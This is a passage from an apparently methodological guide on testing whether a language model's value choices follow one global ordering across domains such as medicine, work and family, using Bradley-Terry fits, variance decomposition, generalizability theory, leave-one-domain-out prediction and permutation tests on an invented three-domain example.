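Lee also had each model write five different stories for every combination of value pair, domain, severity and time pressure. All five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. This measure is stricter than the first because one different choice out of five counts as a failure. In a set of five that isn't unanimous, either 40% or 60% of the pairs of choices agree. For the model with the lowest score, two stories therefore lead to the same choice 74% to 83% of the time. That is still well below the agreement on repeated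 prompts, so details of the story affect the choice much more than randomness does.

Value utilities can't account for scenario details that the value labels leave out. Suppose a model chooses honesty over care 65% of the time across medical scenarios. If it chooses honesty 65% of the time in each scenario, the lowest possible log loss is 0.647, and the true utilities reach it. If it always chooses honesty in 65% of the scenarios and always chooses care in the rest, the lowest possible loss is zero, but the utilities still give 0.647. A large gap between the own-domain fit and the repeat limit therefore shows that the scenarios differ in ways the value labels don't capture, but it isn't evidence that the model's values depend on the domain.

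The limit also depends on the kind of question. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values expressed in ten long answers to the same question. The values were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for survey questions on subjects such as technology, crime and politics. The researcher should measure the limit separately in each domain, at the temperature used in the main test.

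### Share recovered

Share recovered places the transferred ordering between a baseline and the own-domain fit:

share recovered = (baseline loss − transferred loss) / (baseline loss − own-domain loss)

A share of 0% means the transferred ordering predicts only as well as the baseline, and 100% means it predicts as well as the own-domain fit. A negative share means it predicts worse than the baseline.

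The measure adapts completeness, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses to compare economic models with the best achievable prediction. In one test, a model of how people play simple games predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another. The second set was easier to predict, with a lowest achievable error rate of 34% compared with 41% in the first, so the model was about equally complete in both sets (68% in the first and 67% in the second).

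The table shows the log losses in the invented example. The own-domain row uses the true utilities, as if the researcher had unlimited data.

| Predictor | Medicine | Work | Family | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.885 | 0.796 |
| Transferred ordering | 0.581 | 0.651 | 0.914 | 0.715 |
| Transferred, utilities halved | 0.624 | 0.656 | 0.759 | 0.680 |
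| True own-domain utilities | 0.533 | 0.503 | 0.664 | 0.567 |
| Share recovered | 70% | 22% | −770% | −18% |
| Share recovered, utilities halved | 43% | 20% | −230% | 11% |

With a coin flip as the baseline, the mean share is (0.693 − 0.715) / (0.693 − 0.567), or about −18%. Halving the utilities raises it to about 11%, which means the ordering then brings only about a ninth of the improvement that a new domain's own utilities would bring.

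The family figure is −770% because the model has weak priorities there. Even its true utilities improve on a coin flip by only 0.029, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any difference. The problem is worse with real data, because an own-domain fit to 48 independent answers would have an expected loss of about 0.685. That would change the share to nearly −2,800%, even with the same transferred forecasts. If the own-domain fit did worse than the coin flip, the denominator would be negative, and a bad transferred ordering could get a positive share.

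When the ceiling is this close to the baseline, the researcher should report that domain's losses but not a share. Blandfort and Pawar drop cases where a model's behaviour is too noisy or too constant for a meaningful comparison. They choose these cases from the measured behaviour alone, so the choice can't favour one prediction method. For an overall share, the researcher should average the losses across domains before dividing. Averaging the three domain shares in the example would give −226% instead of −18%.

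Andrews and colleagues also use a simpler ratio called transfer deterioration, which is the transferred error divided by the own-domain error. It is more stable, but it can make a useless forecast look good. In the family domain, for example, a coin flip's loss is only 1.04 times that of the true utilities.

The share recovered also depends on the baseline. When the baseline is the other models' average ordering, which has a loss of 0.632, the share recovered with halved utilities falls from 11% to −72%.

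### What to report

At a minimum, a study should report:

1. The log loss and accuracy of the coin flip, position-only model, transferred ordering and own-domain fit, for each domain and on average, with intervals.
2. The transferred ordering's score at both full and matched training size, along with the number of scenarios in each fit.
3. The average loss with shuffled value labels, and how many assignments beat the correct one.
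4. The losses of one text predictor and of the other models' average ordering, both fitted on the same training domains.
5. The agreement between repeated answers in each domain, with the number of repeats and the temperature.
6. Share recovered, calculated from the mean losses, with the baseline and ceiling named.

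## Splitting the variation in choices into global and domain-specific parts

In the invented example, an ordering fitted on two of the three domains predicts the remaining one worse than a coin flip, on average. The prediction score alone doesn't show how much the domains differ, because it also depends on how many domains are in the fit. A variance decomposition measures the differences directly by fitting all the domains together.

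### The hierarchical logistic model

The usual tool is a hierarchical logistic model, which adds terms for domains, value pairs and scenarios to the Bradley-Terry model. When scenario s in domain d sets value a against value b, the log-odds of choosing a are

[u(a) − u(b)] + [δ_d(a) − δ_d(b)] + c(a, b) + e(s)

plus the position and wording terms from the simpler fit.

| Term | What it describes | Variance component |
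|---|---|---|
| u(a) | The global utility of value a | V |
| δ_d(a) | The departure of a's utility in domain d from u(a) | I |
| c(a, b) | A preference between a and b that their utilities don't explain | C |
| e(s) | A preference particular to scenario s | S |

The regression is hierarchical because it treats all terms of the same kind as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The researcher estimates the variance of each distribution, and these variances are the components in the last column.

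The first two terms are the shared core and the domain deviations described earlier.

The value-pair term covers a mismatch that occurs in every domain. Suppose honesty beats autonomy less often than the other two pairs imply, by the same amount in medicine, at work and in the family. This shouldn't count as domain dependence, because it doesn't vary by domain. With only three values, the researcher can't estimate the term's variance, because the two utility gaps account for two of the three pairs and leave a single number. Six values give 15 pairs and five utility gaps, which leaves ten numbers, enough for a rough estimate.

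The scenario term covers details that aren't in the value labels. With a medical gap of 0.6, the model tells the truth in 65% of typical conflicts between honesty and care. If the approaching surgery in the scenario about the patient's scan lowers the log-odds of telling the truth by 1.1, the rate for that scenario falls to 38%. Without this term, the effects of a few unusual scenarios could be mistaken for a separate value ordering.

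Tests of correctness suggest that such differences between items are large compared with the randomness in repeated answers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran reasoning systems 30 times on each of six tasks. Most of the variation in scores came from the individual questions and from how particular systems did on particular questions and tasks. Repeat effects alone accounted for about 1%, and about a quarter of the variation had no identified source. These figures may not carry over to value conflicts, but they are a good reason to include the scenario term.

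Research on human preferences has long used extra terms like these. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews versions of the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models for several judges who compare the same objects. In one version, each object's worth to a judge departs randomly from its average worth. Another version adds an error for each pair. The domain-by-value term is the same kind of departure as in the first version, with domains in place of judges.

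### Why the domain has no term of its own

Suppose that everything matters more in medicine, and every value's utility there rises by 2. Honesty now has 2.8 and care 2.2, but the gap is still 0.6, so the model still chooses honesty 65% of the time. Anything that raises both options equally cancels out:

[u(a) + m] − [u(b) + m] = u(a) − u(b)

The same is true of people. Cattelan notes that a judge's age can't enter such a regression unless it changes how the judge values particular objects. *Discrete choice models*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of travellers choosing between a train, a plane, a bus and a car. A traveller's income is the same whichever they choose, so it can affect the choice only if its effect differs between kinds of transport.

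A domain can affect two-option choices in two ways besides shifting particular values from their global strengths. It can make the model favour one kind of option regardless of the values involved, such as the option listed first or the one that requires action. If the model leans towards action in medicine by 0.5, it chooses honesty over care 75% of the time when honesty requires action and 52% when care does. A domain can also stretch or shrink all the gaps between values by a common scale factor. If the regression doesn't include this factor, differences in scale appear as domain-by-value interaction.

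Many researchers would add a separate intercept for each domain out of habit. The meaning of this intercept depends on how they coded the outcome. If 1 stands for choosing the first option, the intercept measures the model's position bias in that domain. If 1 stands for taking action, it measures the model's lean towards action. Under either coding, the intercept doesn't measure how strongly values affect the model's choices in that domain.

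Ratings can show that a model considers values more important overall in one domain than in another. If a model rates the importance of honesty, care and autonomy at 9, 8 and 6 in medicine and at 6, 5 and 3 in the family, its medical ratings are 3 points higher for every value. In a choice experiment, the model could still make the same choices in both domains.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) show how large such a main effect can be. They had seven language models rate 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on qualities such as sentiment and clarity. On average, differences between the transcripts accounted for 34.4% of the variation in scores. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others throughout, and the remaining 32.2% from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. By a conventional standard, averaging over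 the seven models made the ranking of the transcripts reliable for ten of the 13 measures, but made the score levels reliable for only five. Value choices have no levels to recover, so the researcher can only ask about relative strength.

The sum-to-zero rule therefore fixes the domain main effect at zero in advance, so a 0% entry for it in a results table comes from this convention rather than from the data.

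### The shares in the three-domain example

The table below gives the average utilities in the invented example and each domain's departures from them.

| Value | Average utility | Medicine | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Care | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Autonomy | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The simplest calculation describes only these three domains. The mean square of the average utilities is 0.72/3 = 0.24. The nine departures have a total sum of squares of 1.92 and a mean square of 1.92/9 = 0.213. The global share is then

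0.24 / (0.24 + 0.213) = 53%

Half of the interaction comes from the family domain, and honesty accounts for 54% of it. These figures are worth reporting next to the share because they show where the ordering fails.

A global share of 53% is weaker evidence of a common value ordering than it seems, because three domains with nothing in common would still have a descriptive global share of about 33% on average. Utilities from unrelated domains rarely cancel out exactly when averaged, and with D such domains the share is about 1/D on average.

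To say something about domains outside the study, the researcher treats medicine, work and family as a sample and corrects for this leftover:

1. Divide the sum of squared departures by the number of departures that are free to vary. Each row and each column must sum to zero, so that number is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, and the interaction component I is 1.92/4 = 0.48.
2. Calculate the variance of the average utilities in the same way. Two of the three are free to vary, so the variance is 0.72/2 = 0.36.
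3. Subtract the part of this variance that the departures would produce by chance, which is I/3 = 0.16. The value component V is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

The global share is now 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.48), or 29%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) distinguishes the finite-population variance, which describes the units in the study, from the superpopulation variance, which describes the uncertainty in predicting a new unit. According to *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, the finite-population variance is rarely of interest, because someone who cares about particular units will usually compare them one by one, and someone looking for a general law will treat them as part of a larger population. A global ordering is a general law, so 29% is the relevant figure for claiming that the model has one. The 53% figure suits a company that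 will use the model only in these three domains, though the company should also look at each domain separately.

Interpreting the domains as a sample relies on a strong assumption, because nobody drew medicine, work and family at random from all possible domains. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, since others could have taken their place, but treats language models and temperature settings as fixed, since researchers usually choose them deliberately. Researchers choose domains deliberately too. The 29% therefore applies to domains that differ from these three about as much as the three differ from each other, and it may be far too optimistic for a domain like military planning. The interval around the interaction component is also very wide because there are only three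 domains.

The value component can be negative. For the unrelated orderings in the first table of utilities, the descriptive share is 14%, but V is −0.27 because the average utilities vary less than expected from chance alone. Researchers usually report a negative component as zero, meaning that there is no evidence in the data of a shared ordering, though a weak one could still exist.

### Three denominators

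A global share also depends on what counts as the total. The narrowest denominator contains only the utilities, as in the calculation above:

V / (V + I)

A broader one contains all systematic variation, including the value-pair and scenario terms. These terms affect the gap between two options directly, while utilities enter the gap twice, once for each value. The variance of a difference between two independent utilities is twice the variance of one, so V and I count double:

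2V / (2V + 2I + C + S)

The broadest denominator adds the noise in individual choices. In the random-utility model behind Bradley-Terry, each option's noise follows a Gumbel distribution, whose variance is π²/6. The difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, or 3.29:

2V / (2V + 2I + C + S + 3.29)

The next table shows all three for the example, where C is zero. The last column adds a scenario variance of 1, which gives the model's choice rates a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between scenarios when they are near 50%.

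| Denominator | No scenario variance | Scenario variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities only | 29% | 29% |
| All systematic variation | 29% | 17% |
| All choice variation | 9% | 7% |

The same model can therefore have a global share of 29% or 7%. A reader who sees only the 7% figure might conclude that the model's values depend almost entirely on the domain, but most of the other 93% is noise.

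The broadest share can be low even when the ordering is perfectly global. If a model has utilities of 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0 in every domain, its utilities-only share is 100%. But its value component is 0.84, so values account for only 1.68/(1.68 + 3.29), or 34%, of all choice variation. The 34% measures how decisive the model's priorities are, not whether they change between domains. The utilities-only share is the best measure of that, and the other two shares show how much values matter compared with everything else.

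The 3.29 comes from the choice of a logistic curve, so it isn't a direct measure of a model's randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model may give the same answer every time it sees a scenario. The regression can then explain the answers only with very large scenario terms, and the estimates of V, I and S all grow together. In that case, using one answer per scenario and leaving out e(s) is safer, because the logistic noise then stands for differences between scenarios. One answer per scenario isn't enough to separate those differences from the noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has the same problem because it uses one score for each combination of conditions, and it treats the highest-order interaction and pure error as a single remainder.

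### Sampling error looks like domain dependence

The calculation in the example used the model's true utilities. With real data, a researcher might fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each domain and apply the same three steps to the estimates. This overestimates the interaction, because sampling error also makes the estimates differ between domains.

Suppose each domain contains n independent answers for every pair of k values. Fitting each domain separately then adds at least about 4/(k × n) to the interaction component. It adds more when the gaps are wide, because lopsided choices give less information about the size of a gap. The next table shows the effect on a model whose value component is 0.20 and whose ordering is exactly the same in every domain. Its true global share is 100%.

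| Answers per pair and domain | Spurious interaction | Apparent global share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.133 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.067 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.013 | 94% |

Hierarchical estimation corrects for this by fitting everything at once. The regression compares how much choices differ between domains with how much they would differ by chance, given the number of scenarios, and attributes only the excess to I. It also shrinks each estimated departure towards zero, and shrinks it more when I is small. If I is 0.48 and the sampling variance is 0.067, an estimated departure of −0.8 for honesty in the family shrinks to −0.70, about 88% of its original size. If I were only 0.05, it would shrink to −0.34, or 43%, because a large departure would more likely be due to chance.

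This is the ridge penalty from the simpler fit, except that the data now determine its strength. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which builds a dataset of questions about mental healthcare, uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model for a similar reason. Fitting a simple model to each question would risk overfitting, so the hierarchical version adds parameters for individual annotators.

Messing fits such a regression by restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for estimating variance components, with a separate random term for each source. That analysis treats right and wrong answers as ordinary numbers, but a logistic version gave almost the same result on a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for 71.4% of the variance in the average score in the logistic version and 72.2% in the original. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian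 estimation, which provides an interval for every component. For value choices, each row of data contains two values with opposite signs, so the software must allow two members of the same group in one row, with weights of 1 and −1.

The correction relies on assumptions about the noise, so it is worth checking on simulated data. The researcher generates choices from a single global ordering, with the same domains, pairs and number of scenarios as the real study, and runs the whole analysis on these choices. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large the estimated interaction is when the true interaction is zero.

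*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) did this for a study of question formats. In 200 simulated studies where the format had no effect on preferences, the analysis still attributed an average of 27.8% of the model-specific variation to format, and at least 36.5% in the top 5% of studies. The real data gave 87.6%, well above the highest simulated value of 44.2%. The simulations are needed to tell how much of the 87.6% the method could have produced by itself.

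### Generalizability theory

The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) and Robert Brennan developed further in a 2001 textbook. The theory is used to estimate how much a measurement depends on the conditions in which it is made. A student's essay mark, for example, reflects the student's ability but also the topic and the examiner. In the theory's terms, the students are the object of measurement, and the topics and examiners are facets. In a test of a global ordering, the values are the object of measurement and the domains are a facet.

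The analysis usually starts from mean squares, as in the three-domain example, and works down from the most complex interaction to the main effects. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes keeping negative estimates in the calculation until all the other components are known, then reporting them as zero. Setting them to zero earlier would distort the other estimates.

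The theory's main summary is the generalizability coefficient. For value utilities averaged over D domains, it is

V / (V + I/D)

if the researcher has enough scenarios to ignore sampling error. The coefficient gives the share of the variance in the averaged utilities that comes from the global ordering. It is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.16) = 0.56 for the three domains in the example and would be 0.81 for ten. More domains make the average ordering more reliable, but they don't make the model more consistent. The utilities-only share stays at 29%.

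Hung applied the theory to language models' preferences about their own treatment, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes in five formats, including a forced choice and a direct request for an exchange rate. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the decomposition covers the other five. Only 12.4% of the variation that distinguished one model from another was the same in every format. The same component was 2.7% of all the variation in scores, so the percentage again depends heavily on the denominator.

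These figures cover only what is distinctive about each model, so they leave out preferences that the models share, which a global ordering may include. Adding the average preference for each outcome to the stable part, and the average effect of the format on each outcome to the unstable part, gives a stable share of about 30% for a single model's whole profile. That is still low, but more than twice the headline figure. A researcher should state whether a share describes a model's whole profile or only what is distinctive about it.

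Hung's projections also show that adding formats helps more than adding repeats. With five formats and five repeats, the coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. For the same reason, writing more medical scenarios can't make up for having too few domains.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is closer to a test of domains, because its facets include four safety benchmarks with different subjects. It compared five language models on these benchmarks under four scaffolds, the software around a model that structures its work. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up about 58.8% of the random variance, so a model that was safer on one benchmark was often not safer on another. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, and leaving out the benchmark on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised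 it to 0.58. The average across benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which ones are included.

The size of an interaction can also vary with the kind of task. Uppadhyay and colleagues decomposed the scores of seven models on multilingual benchmarks. Differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding tasks, so a single ranking of models summarised the results on those tasks well. On reasoning tasks, the interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest component, at 46.3%, and they recommend reporting each benchmark separately. Value orderings are likewise better reported separately for each domain when I is larger than V, as in the invented example.

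### From shares to predictions

The components also explain why the transferred ordering did worse than a coin flip. Suppose a researcher averages the utilities from D − 1 domains and uses them for the domain left out. The global part is correct, but two errors remain. The forecast misses the new domain's own departure, which has variance I, and it includes the average departure of the training domains, which has variance I/(D − 1). The expected squared error in each utility is therefore

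I + I/(D − 1)

A coin flip corresponds to utilities of zero. It also misses the new domain's departure, and it misses the global utility as well, so its expected squared error is

V + I

The new domain's departure costs both forecasts the same amount. Without shrinkage, the transferred ordering is therefore better only if

V > I/(D − 1)

In the example, V is 0.20 and I/(D − 1) is 0.48/2 = 0.24, so the ordering predicts worse than assuming no preference, with a squared error of 0.72 compared with 0.68. These values exactly match the average errors across the three domains when each domain's sum of squared errors is divided by two, the number of utilities that are free to vary.

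Adding training domains would solve the problem even if the model's behavior stayed the same. The next table keeps V at 0.20 and I at 0.48 and varies only the number of domains in the study. Predicting no preference gives an error of 0.68 in every row.

| Domains | Error without shrinkage | Best multiplier | Error with best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
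| 10 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The ordering would need at least four domains to beat a coin flip on this measure. Two studies of the same language model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one used three domains and the other used ten. The variance components don't depend on the number of domains in this way, although the researcher needs many domains to estimate them well.

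Even with unlimited domains, the squared error in a new domain's utilities falls only from 0.68 to 0.48, a reduction of 29%. This is the utilities-only share, which is therefore the largest fraction of that error that a global ordering can remove.

The best multiplier in the table is the generalizability coefficient for the D − 1 training domains:

V / (V + I/(D − 1))

Without shrinkage, the ordering predicts better than assuming no preference exactly when this coefficient is above 0.5. With three domains it is 0.45, which is why halving the utilities worked so well earlier. In a true held-out test, the researcher would have to estimate V and I from the training domains alone, and two domains are too few for that.

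The condition uses squared errors in utilities, while predictions are scored mainly by log loss. The two are closely related when errors are moderate. The excess log loss over that of the true utilities is roughly p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in the gap between two utilities, where p is the true choice rate. The squared error in a gap is twice that in a utility, and p(1 − p) is around 0.2 in the example, so the estimated excess loss is 0.144 for the transferred ordering and 0.136 for the coin flip. The actual values are 0.148 and 0.126. The two measures can disagree when the gaps are very wide or the condition is nearly met, and the researcher should then go by the log loss.

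Individual forecasts can still be wrong when the condition holds, because V and I are averages over all values and domains. For the shared core with deviations in the first table of utilities, V is about 0.78 and I about 0.20 when the three domains are treated as a sample, so V's share is 80%. The transferred ordering has a squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.97 for predicting no preference, but it still ranks honesty above care in the family domain, where the model usually chooses care.

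## How sure one can be with few domains

In the invented example, a global ordering accounts for 29% of the variance in utilities. The estimate uses 1,800 answers, but it depends heavily on which domains are included. Dropping family raises it to 75%, while dropping work lowers it to about 13% and dropping medicine lowers it to 0%. By comparison, when Messing dropped each of three AI judges in turn from an analysis of safety ratings, the share of variance involving judges stayed between 68% and 83%. Asking more questions in these three domains would make the example's three leave-one-out estimates more precise, but wouldn't bring them closer together.

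### Two claims and two units

Claims about the three domains studied and claims about new domains need different intervals, just as the variance decomposition gave them different global shares. For the domains studied, the scenarios are the sample, because the researcher could have written others on the same subjects. If the claim is about new domains, the sample is the domains themselves, so the sample size is three.

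*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

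The next table gives three 95% intervals for the example's mean log loss of 0.715. They assume that each value pair has 20 scenarios in each domain and that the model gives the same answer all ten times it is asked about a scenario. The fitted utilities are held fixed.

| Unit treated as independent | Number | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1,800 | 0.695 to 0.735 |
| Scenario | 180 | 0.651 to 0.779 |
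| Domain | 3 | 0.28 to 1.15 |

The interval based on answers excludes 0.693, the score for a coin flip, so the ordering looks reliably worse than guessing in these domains. But that interval is calculated as if ten identical answers were ten pieces of evidence. The interval based on scenarios includes 0.693. The interval based on domains, which uses a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, is so wide that the average score in new domains could be excellent or terrible.

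Real evaluations have the same problem with repeated answers. *GYROval* asked most of its models about 225 scenarios 30 times each. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, and the median effective sample size was 227. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On another reading test, the same correction increased it by only 10%, so a researcher has to estimate the correction from the data.

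*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a medical example in which 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 units if the claim is about new people. Collecting more data from the same units can even make confidence intervals less reliable. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals that left out the error from the choice of prompt and judge contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while that error stayed the same.

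To compute an interval for the domains studied, the researcher can draw scenarios with replacement within each combination of value pair and domain, keeping all the answers to a scenario together, and rerun the whole leave-one-domain-out analysis, including the fit, on each sample. Two thousand repetitions are usually enough. If several domains share seeds, the researcher should draw seeds instead of scenarios. The most useful interval is for the difference in loss between the ordering and a baseline on the same scenarios. Miller recommends paired differences of this kind for comparing two models, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

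Resampling the domains with replacement doesn't work with only three, since one resample in nine would contain the same domain three times. Standard errors clustered by domain don't solve this either. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) notes that the usual estimator can be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters.

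### Scores from overlapping training sets

The domain interval in the table also treats the three scores as independent, which they aren't. The medical scenarios are in the training data for both the work and family scores, so rewriting them would change all three scores. According to *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020), any two training sets in K-fold cross-validation share a proportion (K − 2)/(K − 1) of their data. With three domains that is half, and with ten it is 89%.

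According to *Estimating the standard error of cross-validation-based estimators of classifier performance* (2019), errors from different folds should be positively correlated, because similar training sets lead to similar mistakes. Domains can differ much more than the random folds this reasoning is about, so it's harder to predict whether their scores will be positively or negatively correlated.

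We can't simply estimate the correlation and correct for it. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. An earlier version with the same title (2003) finds that naive estimators may grossly underestimate it. The closest match to the problem here is *Multiple-Source Cross-Validation* (Geras and Sutton, 2013), which develops better estimators for data from several sources, but no estimator can make up for having only three sources.

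Leaving out larger groups of domains probably wouldn't make the score less variable. Baygin and colleagues warn that leaving out one unit at a time can give a highly variable score, but *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) argues that doing so generally gives the lowest variance of any K-fold design. That argument relies on a large-sample approximation, so it may not hold for three domains.

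The score can also be biased. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) discusses the bias that arises when the test data are more or less closely related to the training data than future cases will be. If one language model wrote the scenarios for all three domains, the family scenarios probably resemble the medical ones more than real family questions would.

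Beating a baseline in all three of three domains is weak evidence that the ordering has a real advantage. If it had none, and each domain were an independent coin toss, it would still beat the baseline in all three one time in eight. With five domains, the chance falls to one in 32, so a researcher needs at least five for a win in every domain to meet the usual 5% standard.

### The interval for the interaction component

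The departures from the average utilities in the example have a sum of squares of 1.92 on 4 degrees of freedom, which gives an interaction component I of 0.48. If the interactions are normally distributed and we know the utilities without error, the sum of squares divided by the true I follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. This distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14 with 95% probability, so the interval for I runs from

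1.92 / 11.14 = 0.17 to 1.92 / 0.484 = 4.0

These two ends describe very different models. Suppose a model chooses honesty over care 65% of the time in a typical domain. If I is 0.17, the rate is 50% or 77% in a domain one standard deviation away, depending on the direction. If I is 4.0, it is 10% or 97%. The global share is just as uncertain. Its interval runs from 0% to about 76% under the same assumptions, if honesty, care and autonomy are the only values of interest.

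The interval for *I* can't include zero, because its calculation treats every difference between domains as real. When the utilities are estimated, some of the difference is sampling error. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that the data in a hierarchical model can never rule out a group variance of zero.

Gelman also reanalyzed a study of exam coaching in eight schools, using data from only three. Under a flat prior, which treats every standard deviation between schools as equally plausible in advance, the posterior distribution of that standard deviation had a long tail of unreasonably high values. A half-Cauchy prior, which makes very large values less plausible without excluding them, removed most of that tail.

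In the example, a flat prior on the standard deviation gives an interval for I of 0.21 to 8.9, and a half-Cauchy prior of scale 1 gives 0.18 to 3.5, so the upper limit depends heavily on the prior. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) suggests repeating the analysis with a different family of priors, and with three domains a researcher should always do so.

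Maximum likelihood has the opposite problem. *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* (Chung, Gelman and colleagues, 2015) notes that its estimates are often degenerate when there are few groups, which for a single component means an estimate of exactly zero. Suppose V is 0.20 and I is 0.08, so the true global share is about 71%. With three domains and 20 scenarios per pair in each, roughly a quarter of studies would estimate I as zero and report a perfectly global ordering.

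### Shuffling the domain labels

A permutation test checks whether the domains studied differ at all, without assuming normal interactions:

1. Calculate a measure of the differences between domains, such as the sum of squared departures.
2. Take all the scenarios for one value pair, such as honesty against care, and shuffle their domain labels. Do the same for every other pair.
3. Recalculate the measure with the shuffled labels.
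4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original, counting the original as one of them.

Shuffling labels within each value pair preserves each domain's mix of conflicts. If the domains share seeds, the researcher should shuffle labels only among versions of the same seed.

When the researcher shuffles the data, all the answers to a scenario must stay together. If a model gives the same answer all ten times it is asked about a scenario, and the researcher shuffles those answers separately, a test meant to reject wrongly 5% of the time would do so about 97% of the time.

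In the example, with one choice per scenario, the model would choose honesty over care in about 13 of 20 medical conflicts, 17 of 20 work conflicts and 7 of 20 family conflicts. A chi-square approximation to the test, applied to all three value pairs together, gives a p-value of about 0.001. A researcher can therefore be confident that these three domains differ, but still knows very little about how much a fourth would differ.

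A small p-value is evidence that the domain affects the model's choices even when the same two values are in conflict. The cause may be confusing or low-stakes family scenarios rather than a different ranking of the values. A large p-value doesn't prove that the model has one global ordering, because the test may have too few scenarios to detect a difference.

*GYROval* compared the rankings of 20 models across seven subjects, with about 16 scenarios per subject on each of its two scales. With so few scenarios, the rankings would differ somewhat by chance even if the subject had no effect. To estimate the highest agreement it could expect, the study used a related shuffle, exchanging matched scenarios between subjects 800 times. A researcher comparing value rankings across domains needs the same kind of estimate.

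### Planning by simulation

Before writing the scenarios, a researcher can simulate the study to see whether it could answer the question:

1. Choose plausible variance components for values, domain-by-value interactions, value pairs and scenarios.
2. Draw utilities from them and generate a choice for every scenario in the planned design.
3. Run leave-one-domain-out prediction and the variance decomposition on these choices.
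4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and record how often each test leads to the right conclusion and how wide the intervals are.
5. Vary the number of domains and scenarios, and include a case with no interaction.

A quick calculation shows roughly what to expect. If a design has D domains and n scenarios per value pair in each, the variance of an average utility gap, as an estimate for domains in general, is about

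(2I + 3.3/n) / D

The 3.3/n is the sampling error for three values, assuming choice rates like those in the example and one independent choice per scenario. The table uses I = 0.48, and its last column roughly accounts for sampling error.

| Domains | Scenarios per pair and domain | Total scenarios | Standard error of a gap | 95% interval for I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 180 | 0.61 | 0.12 to 4.6 |
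| 3 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 0.57 | 0.17 to 4.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 180 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 2.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 180 | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 180 | 0.32 | 0.14 to 1.2 |

Spreading the original 180 scenarios over ten domains helps much more than writing 100 times as many for the same three domains, which barely helps. Using 20 domains brings a smaller gain and leaves only nine scenarios per domain, too few for a useful own-domain fit. A better study would use ten domains with 20 scenarios per pair in each domain, for a total of 600.

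Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance comes from. In the analysis of safety ratings, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. But a pilot with three domains can't estimate I precisely, so the researcher should simulate the study with values of I near both ends of its interval.

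### Many models, and decisions made in advance

Testing more models makes a false positive more likely. If 20 models really have the same utilities in every domain and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one fails a permutation test at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for evaluations with many models, many benchmarks and repeated answers.

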